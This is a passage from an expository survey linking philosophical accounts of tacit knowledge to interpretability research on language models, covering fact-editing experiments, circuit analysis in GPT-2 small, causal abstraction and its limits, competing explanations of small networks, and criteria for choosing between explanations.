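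A further objection is that Evans's definitions are circular. He defines knowing a name by what the speaker does with predicates, and knowing a predicate by what the speaker does with names. Wright grants that we ordinarily think of understanding a word this way, as an ability to understand sentences that contain it if we also understand the other words. But he wants an account of a disposition to specify what it does, and when, without relying on another disposition that we can explain only through the first. The circularity is less of a problem if researchers can find the physical states, because they can then check directly how the states work together.

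Finally, Wright complains that philosophers of language never behaved as if Evans were right. They took the division into names and predicates largely from Gottlob Frege's logic, without first collecting data on which expressions people learn and lose together. He concedes this may only show that they hadn't absorbed Evans's account.

Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. We could begin to explain how pigeons find their way home by writing a program that turns what a pigeon can sense into a direction of flight. We could write it without experimenting on pigeons, but we would need experiments to find out whether a pigeon's brain carries it out. We needn't suppose that the pigeon believes the program's instructions. In the same way, philosophers could devise a theory of meaning and leave scientists to find out how speakers embody it. The program must have finitely many parts, because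 we have no idea how to build a machine that stores infinitely many independent pieces of information. But Wright sees no reason why each axiom should have its own physical state.

This makes the theory easier to satisfy than Davies's version, but it raises Quine's question again, because a list of 100 T-sentences is also a program with finitely many parts. Something must determine whether a speaker embodies the list or the theory of names and predicates. Wright says we urgently need an account of what it is to embody information. The mirror constraint is at least the start of such an account.

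The 2020 essay accepts that learning, loss and revision can narrow down the possible theories, but denies that this has anything to do with knowledge. A speaker may not grasp the concepts in the theory, and doesn't use its axioms as reasons for anything.

### Davies's conditions for neural networks

Nobody can delete one state from a speaker's brain to see which sentences are lost, but researchers can run similar experiments on neural networks. In 1990 Davies asked whether such networks could have tacit knowledge of rules. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes up his answer and sets aside whether "knowledge" is the right word, because explaining a network depends on whether the rule corresponds to a cause.

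Budding gives the example of a network that labels pictures of cats and dogs. Its labels may fit both the rule that animals with pointy ears are cats and the rule that animals with slitted pupils are cats. Its label for a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would fit only one of these rules. But even a rule that fits the network's label for every picture might not describe how the network reaches those labels.

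For tacit knowledge, Davies required three things:

- **Semantic description:** the network's inputs and outputs represent something. Budding thinks that the text a language model reads and writes clearly does.
- **Causal systematicity:** where several steps from input to output follow a common pattern of meaning, the same mechanism in the network helps to bring them all about.
- **Syntactic structure:** inputs of the same kind share a physical property that makes the network process them through that mechanism. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.

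A network might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris", and similar prompts about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". If it has memorised each prompt separately, changing the process that produces one answer will not affect the others. If it is causally systematic, one mechanism produces all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, so changing that mechanism should change all of those answers and none of the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. This is Evans's test applied to a network, using prompts instead of sentences and an intervention instead of an injury.

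Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the third condition. These networks represent each item as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no single property, the network may not process them by the same mechanism, so it may fail the second condition too.

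Davies's condition seems too strict. A network could respond the same way to a range of slightly different patterns, much as people recognise a word in many different voices. The condition would put that network in the same class as a look-up table, even if it handled new phrases about coffee well.

Budding therefore proposes a weaker condition, that inputs with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Language models begin by turning words into vectors, called embeddings, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Budding argues that this leads the model to process similar inputs in similar ways.

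The argument needs a qualification for single words. A transformer's embedding layer gives "coffee" the same vector in both phrases, and later layers adjust it to the context, so the input does have the shared property that Davies wanted. But two paraphrases may have few words in common, and only the later layers can give them similar representations. Nearly identical texts can also need different answers, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in" do. Budding accepts that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take the same path through a model, and relies on experiments in which researchers edited facts.

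### Editing a fact

In the main experiment, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked in 2022 for where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to certain MLP layers in the middle of the model. MLP layers process the activation at each word separately, whereas attention layers move information between words.

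Meng and colleagues suggested that an MLP layer stores information as pairs of keys and values. The activation at the last word of "Eiffel Tower" produces a vector k, the key, and the layer's weights W turn it into a vector v = Wk, the value, which carries what the model has stored about the tower. To make the model answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is, they calculated a new value v* that produces that answer, then changed W so that k produces v* instead of v.

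The simplest change of this kind has the following effect on any vector u that reaches the layer:

new output for u = Wu + [(k·u) / (k·k)] (v* − v)

The fraction is 1 when u is the key itself, so the output is v*, and 0 when u is at right angles to the key, so the output doesn't change. A vector of the same length as the key, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it, gets 90 per cent of the change. Meng and colleagues' method also adjusts for the vectors that the layer usually receives, to disturb other facts less.

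The formula shows why Budding's weaker condition could be enough: a paraphrase whose key is only similar to the original prompt's still gets most of the same change. The risk is that an unrelated subject with a similar key would change as well.

Meng and colleagues edited facts in a language model using a single prompt for each fact. The model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases of the prompt too, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. After they edited it to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding concludes that the edited part of the model acts as a common cause of its answers about the tower, and that this is convincing but preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in at least some language models.

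The edit's success on its own prompt is weak evidence, because Meng and colleagues chose v* to produce that answer. Its success on paraphrases is better evidence, because a model that had memorised each prompt separately would have changed its answer only for the prompt used in the edit.

### How far edits spread

Neither measure reached 100 per cent. Budding suggests this may be because some edits missed the common cause, or because the model does not keep the causes of different answers separate. If the model stores facts in superposition, editing one can damage others.

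Some failures follow a pattern. The Eiffel Tower edit that Chalmers describes did not carry over to prompts that started with the city. A person who learned that the tower had moved would get those right too. The edit was stored under the tower's key, and a prompt that starts with Rome doesn't produce that key. This doesn't refute Budding, because causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern. The model can have one cause for all its answers to questions that name the tower and another for those that name the city. But it does mean that the edit changed something narrower than the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

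The experiments also don't show that the model builds facts from parts. A model with a separate entry for each fact and some way of recognising paraphrases would pass both of Meng and colleagues' tests. It would be like Evans's list of 100 T-sentences, with each sentence available in several wordings. To find something like the twenty-one axioms, researchers would have to look for changes that spread across different facts. For example, changing whatever stands for the Eiffel Tower should alter the model's answers about its height, age and architect as well as its location. Changing whatever stands for being located somewhere should affect the answers about every landmark.

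### Where edits work

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing had identified. They concluded that finding where a model stores a fact may not reveal the best place to edit it. Budding takes this to mean that causal tracing may not reliably find the common causes that Davies's second condition requires. Tracing would find only part of them if they extended over several layers, or if several layers did much the same job.

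The result also limits what a successful edit can prove. Information about the tower passes through many layers on its way to the output, and a strong enough change at any of them might replace "Paris" with "Rome". A successful edit therefore shows that the information passes through the edited layer, but not where it came from.

Deleting the suspected cause, as in Evans's cases of loss, avoids this problem because it adds no new information. But deletion can miss a cause that has a duplicate. A speaker with two states for "a", either of which was enough, would lose no sentences when an injury destroyed one of them. Similarly, a network whose layers repeat each other's work would still give its answers about the tower after the deletion, even if the deleted part normally helped to produce every one of them.

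## Causal tests of an explanation

Researchers found this kind of redundancy in 2022 when they studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes one type of sentence. When they disabled the parts that normally produced the answer, other parts took over. Their criteria for a good causal explanation therefore had to allow for backups.

### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 small continue unfinished texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of these texts.

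They proposed a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out the task. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are the components that move information between words. Its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this information to turn the next group's attention away from "John".
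3. That next group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

To see what the circuit can do alone, Wang and colleagues knocked out the other heads. Setting their outputs to zero gave erratic results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output. So they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same form but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Ben went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name occurs twice.

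They measured success by F, the average difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. For the whole model, F is 3.56. If M is the model, C is the circuit, and M∖K is the model with the components in K knocked out, the three criteria for a circuit are:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task about as well as the model, so F(C) ≈ F(M).
- Completeness: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. For any set K of the circuit's components, F(C∖K) ≈ F(M∖K).
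- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. For every component v in C, there is some set K such that knocking out v as well as K changes F substantially.

The tests use the sets K because some components act as backups for others. Suppose head A normally gives the answer, and head B gives it only if A is missing. A circuit containing only A is faithful. But if we knock out A, the whole model still answers correctly and the circuit doesn't, so the circuit is incomplete. If we add B to the circuit, knocking out B alone changes nothing, so B looks irrelevant unless we knock out A too.

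GPT-2 small has heads like B, which copy the name when the regular name movers are missing, and the 26-head circuit includes them. This circuit did much better than a simpler one that was also faithful, but it still failed the hardest tests. It leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues kept running throughout. The model could still do the task when any single MLP layer except the first was removed, but not when all the later ones were removed together.

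All three criteria compare outputs, so they can show that a circuit contains the right heads, but not that anyone has described those heads correctly. If Wang and colleagues had identified the same circuit but misdescribed what the name movers do, every value of F would have been the same. Their evidence for the descriptions came from separate experiments. For example, they calculated what a name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

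### Four requirements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore class faithfulness in this sense as behavioural. They hold that an explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four requirements:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network and not the larger system around it. A chatbot also has a procedure for picking words from the network's probabilities, and may have tools such as a search engine.
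- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could show it to be wrong.

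A prediction of a network's output from its active features can easily be model-level and falsifiable, but it doesn't give the steps that lead from the features to the output. A general law also leaves out the steps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" is true, but a causal-mechanistic explanation would add that the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. The name-moving circuit comes closer to this kind of explanation, but it leaves out what the MLP layers do.

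The second requirement is the hardest to check, because a feature is something researchers posit, whereas an attention head is plainly part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend such posits with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which a theory's success with new predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. This argument works only if a false theory could not easily have passed the same tests.

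Explanatory faithfulness, the stricter standard, requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's activations. But an intermediate value in an algorithm may be a single number, such as the carry in a sum, while an activation is a list of thousands of numbers. Comparing them requires a way to translate one into the other and a test of whether the translation is right, and the theory of causal abstraction provides both.

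### Swapping intermediate values

The Stanford AI Lab introduces the theory with a network that adds three numbers perfectly. Suppose we think it follows an algorithm that computes S = x + y and then S + z. On (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gets S = 3 and outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), it gets S = 9 and outputs 15. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) again but replace S with 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

We can do the same to the network. We run it on (4, 5, 6), store the activation that we think encodes S, and patch it into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the network outputs 12, its output matches the algorithm's. This kind of patching, paired with the corresponding change to an algorithm, is called an interchange intervention.

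One swap is not enough, however. A network that computes y + z first would store 5 + 6 = 11 and also output 1 + 11 = 12. Patching the activation into a run on (1, 3, 5), as in the Stanford AI Lab's example, separates the two possibilities. The table shows what the network would output in each case.

| What the patched activation encodes | Output on (1, 2, 3) | Output on (1, 3, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 14 |
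| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x | 9 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 9 |

Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a network can be right on every ordinary input and still score below 100 per cent. Agreement on swaps is therefore harder to achieve than agreement on ordinary inputs, and Woodward's account of explanation requires the kind of evidence that swaps provide.

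In the formal version, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out, researchers divide the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm, with an optional block for everything left over. A function for each block translates its activations into values of the matching variable. Many different activations may translate into S = 9. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

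translate(network after intervention i) = algorithm after the translation of i

for every intervention i that has a translation. In other words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm.

Networks rarely keep a variable in its own block of neurons. Suppose the adding network has two neurons with values S + 2z and S − 2z. They are 9 and −3 for (1, 2, 3), and 21 and −3 for (4, 5, 6). Patching the first neuron gives an output of 15, and patching the second changes nothing, so neither gives 12. But S is the average of the two values. If we patch the average and keep the difference fixed, the neurons become 15 and 3, so S = 9, z = 3, and the network outputs 12.

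A method called distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It trains a reversible function φ, the alignment map, which rewrites an activation h in new coordinates φ(h). The researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates, then uses φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation. Training adjusts φ so that the network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible.

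*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a success for this method. A network had learned to judge whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for AA and BB or for AB and CD, and no for AA and BC. Researchers suspected that the network compared the objects in each pair and then compared the two results. They could not find these intermediate results in any group of neurons, but they found them once φ could rotate the activation space.

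### The non-linear representation dilemma

A rotation is a linear map, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network, under five assumptions:

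1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

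The theorem covers swaps whose new values come from running the model on other inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally test. Sutter and colleagues consider its assumptions reasonable, and they show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding.

The adding network shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it looks up its answers and never computes x + y. By the second assumption, its activation for (1, 2, 3) differs from its activation for every other input, so we can choose a φ that maps this activation to two coordinates, S = 3 and a label for the input (1, 2, 3). The same φ can map the activation for (4, 5, 6) to S = 9 and a different label.

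The swap gives S = 9 with the label for (1, 2, 3). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activation φ⁻¹ maps it to. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 12, and we choose that one. If we do the same for every other pair of inputs, the network agrees with the algorithm on every swap. But the network still never computes x + y. We built that sum into φ when we chose its first coordinate, and we built in 9 + 3 = 12 when we chose the activation that φ⁻¹ maps the combination to.

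Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps to see whether this happens in practice, again using indirect object identification, with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". With random weights, models of every size reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, although they could not do the task. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but accuracy with the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training.

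Small networks showed a similar pattern on the task of comparing two pairs, reaching more than 80 per cent even with random weights. None of the random networks had learned a method for its task, so the high scores must have come largely from the maps. The experiments also suggest that the fifth assumption matters little in practice, since the maps worked on networks that failed the task.

Some alignments were hard to find. One algorithm for comparing pairs, which began by copying the first object, scored only about 50 per cent with every type of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the networks did seem to encode the object.

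A linear map may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but an unrestricted map can find any variable in any network. A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore not evidence for an explanation.

### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which have much less room to memorise individual inputs. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training and came close to 100 per cent only at the end. The map was also sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself.

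The restriction also assumes that networks encode causal variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite an exception in small networks trained to repeat sequences, where a vector's direction encodes which symbol it stands for and its size encodes the symbol's place in the sequence. But they knew of no large pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, so the assumption may be reasonable for such models.

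A more recent objection is that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to an English language model. The neuron encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect anything. Suppose its value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", while a direction that controls the verb has the value −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. The two subjects then have the values (−3, −1) and (3, −1).

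Now we patch the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from "the woman" into "the man". The result is (0, 2), and the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The verb changes because the diagonal connects a difference in gender to a direction that controls the verb, which makes it look as if gender itself controls the verb's number. This resembles the misleading patch through a dormant pathway, except that here the model always uses the direction that controls the verb.

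Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They found parasite features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that agreement under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

### Complexity and new inputs

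Researchers could penalize complex maps instead of banning them. In the Pythia experiments, the trained model needed a much simpler map than the random model did, so researchers can learn something about a model from how complex its map has to be. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers ran into the same problem in the debate over linear and non-linear probes and never settled it.

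Testing the map on new inputs is more decisive, but the choice of inputs matters. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. The same kind of map had done well on new sentences with familiar names. An algorithm that depends only on the order of the names should work for any names, so a map that fails on unfamiliar ones does not identify that algorithm in the network.

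This is consistent with the theorem, which proves only that a perfect map exists. The map may not be learnable from a limited sample, and a map learned from some inputs may not work on others. Geiger and colleagues report a more positive result from 2025, in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables in language models. For example, they found variables that a model uses to judge whether a price lies between two numbers. These variables helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly after a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as giving the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

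### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger and colleagues place the theorem in an older debate. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that almost anything implements almost any computation if a system only needs states that can be matched with the computation's states. Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the computation's parts. The theorem shows that this added requirement doesn't solve the problem if we can choose the parts freely, much as any language has a compositional semantics if we can choose the meanings freely.

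They nevertheless accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists. Their reason, drawn from Woodward's account of explanation, is that the map lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms and correctly answer every question about what would happen if one of the algorithm's variables were different. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

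They illustrate this with another way of comparing two pairs. The standard algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁), whether the second pair matches (B₂), and whether B₁ and B₂ agree. The alternative computes B₁ and then gets the answer directly from all four objects, without storing B₂. But we can recover B₂ from B₁ and the answer, because the second pair matches exactly when those two agree. A change of variables therefore turns the alternative into the standard algorithm.

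However, the interventions become strange in the translated version. To set B₁ to "match", we have to change a stored value and also replace the rule that computes the answer with one that looks only at the second pair. According to Geiger and colleagues, someone who feels that the alternative doesn't really follow the standard algorithm is responding to how little that algorithm would explain about it.

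In their view, we hardly ever want to explain only the behaviour we have already observed. We also want to know what a system will do with new inputs and after further training. If a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces uses the standard algorithm, we can expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too, as long as they can tell up from down. That prediction depends on the child's way of comparing things extending to arrows, and a map tailored to the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that it does.

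This answer implies that even a Pythia model with random weights implements the algorithm for identifying indirect objects, at least for the names used to train the map. Sutter and colleagues would see this as a reason to reject the definition, while Geiger and colleagues separate implementation from explanation. The disagreement makes little difference to research, because neither side would accept the algorithm as an explanation of the random model.

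### Checking an explanation part by part

Interchange interventions test an explanation's intermediate values by their effect on the output. Some researchers would also require the explanation to be right about each part. Checking each part would immediately reveal the mistake in the inert gender neuron example, because the neuron has no outgoing weights.

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) provides a mathematical framework for such checks. It describes a model by a diagram of its parts and connections, together with the function each part computes. An interpretation gives some of these a meaning people can understand. For example, a variable might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. Every part of a decision tree has such a meaning from the start, but parts of a transformer, such as attention heads, usually have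 none until researchers find one.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply this framework to trained networks. They require that explaining a part by its place in the diagram give the same result as explaining it by the function it computes. In an extended abstract, Gauderis and colleagues write that this rules out "just-so stories that fit behaviour alone". But an empty explanation can easily meet the requirement, since one could truthfully describe every part as "a mathematical function".

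Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call compositional faithfulness. From the explanation of each part, it must be possible to reconstruct what that part computes. If f is a part's real function and f* is the reconstruction, the condition is

d(f, f*) ≤ ε for every part the explanation covers

where d measures the difference between two functions and ε is the largest error allowed. The researcher chooses d, and can measure the difference on ordinary inputs only or under interventions too.

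This condition can reject explanations that pass every interchange intervention. Suppose the first part of an adding network computes x + y + 1, and the second part adds z and subtracts 1. Someone proposes that the first part computes x + y and the second adds z. This proposal correctly predicts every sum and the result of every swap, because the extra 1 always cancels out, but it is wrong about what each part computes. One could defend it by saying that the network encodes x + y on a scale shifted by 1, but then the explanation has to include the shift.

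If every reconstruction is exact, combining them reproduces the network's behaviour exactly, so compositional faithfulness implies behavioural faithfulness. This is less certain if each reconstruction only has to be accurate within a tolerance, because small errors can grow. In a network with ten steps, if each step doubles the error it receives and adds 0.01, the final error is about 10.

Other researchers start with axioms, general conditions that every interpretable model must satisfy. Gauderis and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal by Pietro Barbiero and others that defines interpretability by four symmetries, which are changes that must leave certain things the same. Such conditions are useful for designing interpretable models, but an ordinary trained network may not satisfy them. Gauderis and colleagues argue that their framework leads to similar conditions but treats interpretability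 as a matter of degree, so it also applies to networks that don't fully meet them.

Checking an explanation part by part requires the right parts. Layers and neurons are convenient, but the actual steps of a network's computation may be spread over several layers. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose rewriting a network as a diagram of simpler parts before explaining it. The strict version replaces each original part with a group of new parts that together compute the same function, so the new diagram still describes what the original parts do.

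In practice, researchers relax this requirement and ask only that the whole new diagram behave approximately like the whole network. This brings back the original problem, because a diagram can match the network's behavior without matching how the network produces it. For example, we could rewrite a machine that looks up its sums in a table as a diagram of parts that add digits and carry. We could then explain each of those parts perfectly, even though the machine contains none of them.

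## Choosing between explanations that fit equally well

Causal tests can rule out a bad explanation, but several incompatible explanations may pass them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many pass, using networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every candidate.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Several combinations of simpler logical steps produce XOR, such as "x or y, but not both" or "x without y, or y without x". An explanation must identify which steps the network takes and which neurons carry them out.

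Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A neuron can have two readings if its activation takes more than two values. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1 and a neuron computes x + y, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "x or y". If we count only activations above 1.5, it computes "x and y". Both readings describe the neuron correctly, and each remains possible if the later neurons have readings consistent with it.

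The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that might implement them. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed every interchange intervention, including matches for both algorithms.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but did not solve the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

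Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one input, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output, and so does one containing only B. They are equally small, so we can't choose between them by size. As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, a better experiment is to knock out components. The full network still gives the right output when either A or B is missing, and only the larger circuit, which contains both, predicts this.

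### Circuits in language models

Language models also have many circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, because a large model has so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same result.

But different circuits need not mean different methods. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core that most conditions shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models to use two different rules,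 and the same procedure detected the difference.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different but defensible methods of analysis found circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models and found that alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

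### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers can also disagree about a network without noticing that each has found part of the answer. In one such case, the network had to combine two reorderings of five cards into a single reordering with the same effect. The 120 possible reorderings form what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations that combine in this way. Addition with remainders also forms a group.

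Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each reordering a by a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining reorderings. Each possible answer c then gets the score

tr[ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)]

where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the correct answer, because undoing it puts every card back. For addition with remainders, the matrices are rotations, and the score is the cosine formula that researchers had already found in the small addition network. In the card network, scores from two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs, and removing the rest did not make the network worse.

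In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They found neurons that track sets of reorderings called cosets, such as all those that move the first card to fifth place. Suppose the first reordering moves that card to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to fifth place. One neuron adds a number that depends on m (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) to one that depends on n (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4). The sum is zero exactly when m = n, which means the card has ended up fifth. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify the answer.

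Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit this account, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They also replaced each neuron's ReLU function with one that makes negative sums positive instead of zero. This should help if the neurons only need to distinguish zero from everything else, and it did. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence was also compatible with cosets, because the number of cosets that two reorderings share correlates with the matrix score.

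Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both accounts were right about individual neurons but that neither explained precisely how the neurons combine. They found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors, much as certain rotations rearrange the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron whose value depends on where one of these vectors lands can be described using the matrix, but it takes only a few values, one for each coset. When there is a neuron for every pair of vectors, their contributions add up to a score that depends only on how a candidate answer differs from the correct one.

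Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe. The effects were in the same direction as before, so passing these tests was only weak evidence for the coset account. Wu and colleagues' own account fitted only 55 of the 100 networks they trained. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since presented a theory of how such networks learn, which is most complete for groups where the order of combining elements doesn't matter.

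### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this dispute as a reason to look for general ways of choosing between explanations. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is accuracy, the probability that an explanation E gives to the observations:

Acc(E) = P(x₁, …, xₙ | E)

The logarithm of accuracy is the sum of two further virtues:

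descriptiveness = log P(x₁ | E) + … + log P(xₙ | E)

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Descriptiveness measures how well E predicts each observation separately. Co-explanation measures how much better E predicts the actual observations together than separately, and unification averages that improvement over possible observations.

Suppose two fair coins always land the same way up, and both have just landed heads. An explanation that connects the coins gives this result a probability of ½. It also gives each coin a ½ probability of landing heads, and the product of those two probabilities is ¼. Its co-explanation is therefore log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. An explanation in which the coins are independent gives two heads a probability of ¼, so its co-explanation is zero. After ten matching pairs of tosses, the first explanation would have ten bits more co-explanation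 than the second.

Other virtues include simplicity, success with new observations, and being hard to vary. The last comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who contrasts two explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes when the goddess Demeter is sad because her daughter is visiting Hades. We could replace these characters with others and still predict one winter a year. But the modern explanation relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and changing the tilt would change its predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise its log accuracy minus its complexity.

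### The full trace

The full trace of a network's arithmetic, which lists every calculation between an input and the output, is a good test of these criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has such an explanation. It meets all four of their requirements for mechanistic interpretability because it describes real parts of the model, leaves no gaps between cause and effect, and makes claims that anyone can check. It is also a proof that the network gives that output for that input. Yet someone who read the whole trace might still have no idea how the network adds numbers or chooses a name.

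By the framework's standards, the trace is perfectly accurate but very complex. It doesn't help with new inputs, and it is easy to vary, since a small change to one weight usually makes no difference to how well the network performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also criticize it for treating each input separately. But co-explanation, like unification, is zero for anything that predicts every output with certainty, so we have to rule out the trace mainly on simplicity, and it matters how we measure that.

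### Description length

One way to compare explanations that fit equally well is by description length, the number of bits needed to write each one down. Counting the things each explanation mentions is another way, but it treats a simple part and a complicated one alike. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde and Pearce, 2024) applies description length to sparse autoencoders, whose usual training favours very large dictionaries with few features active at once.

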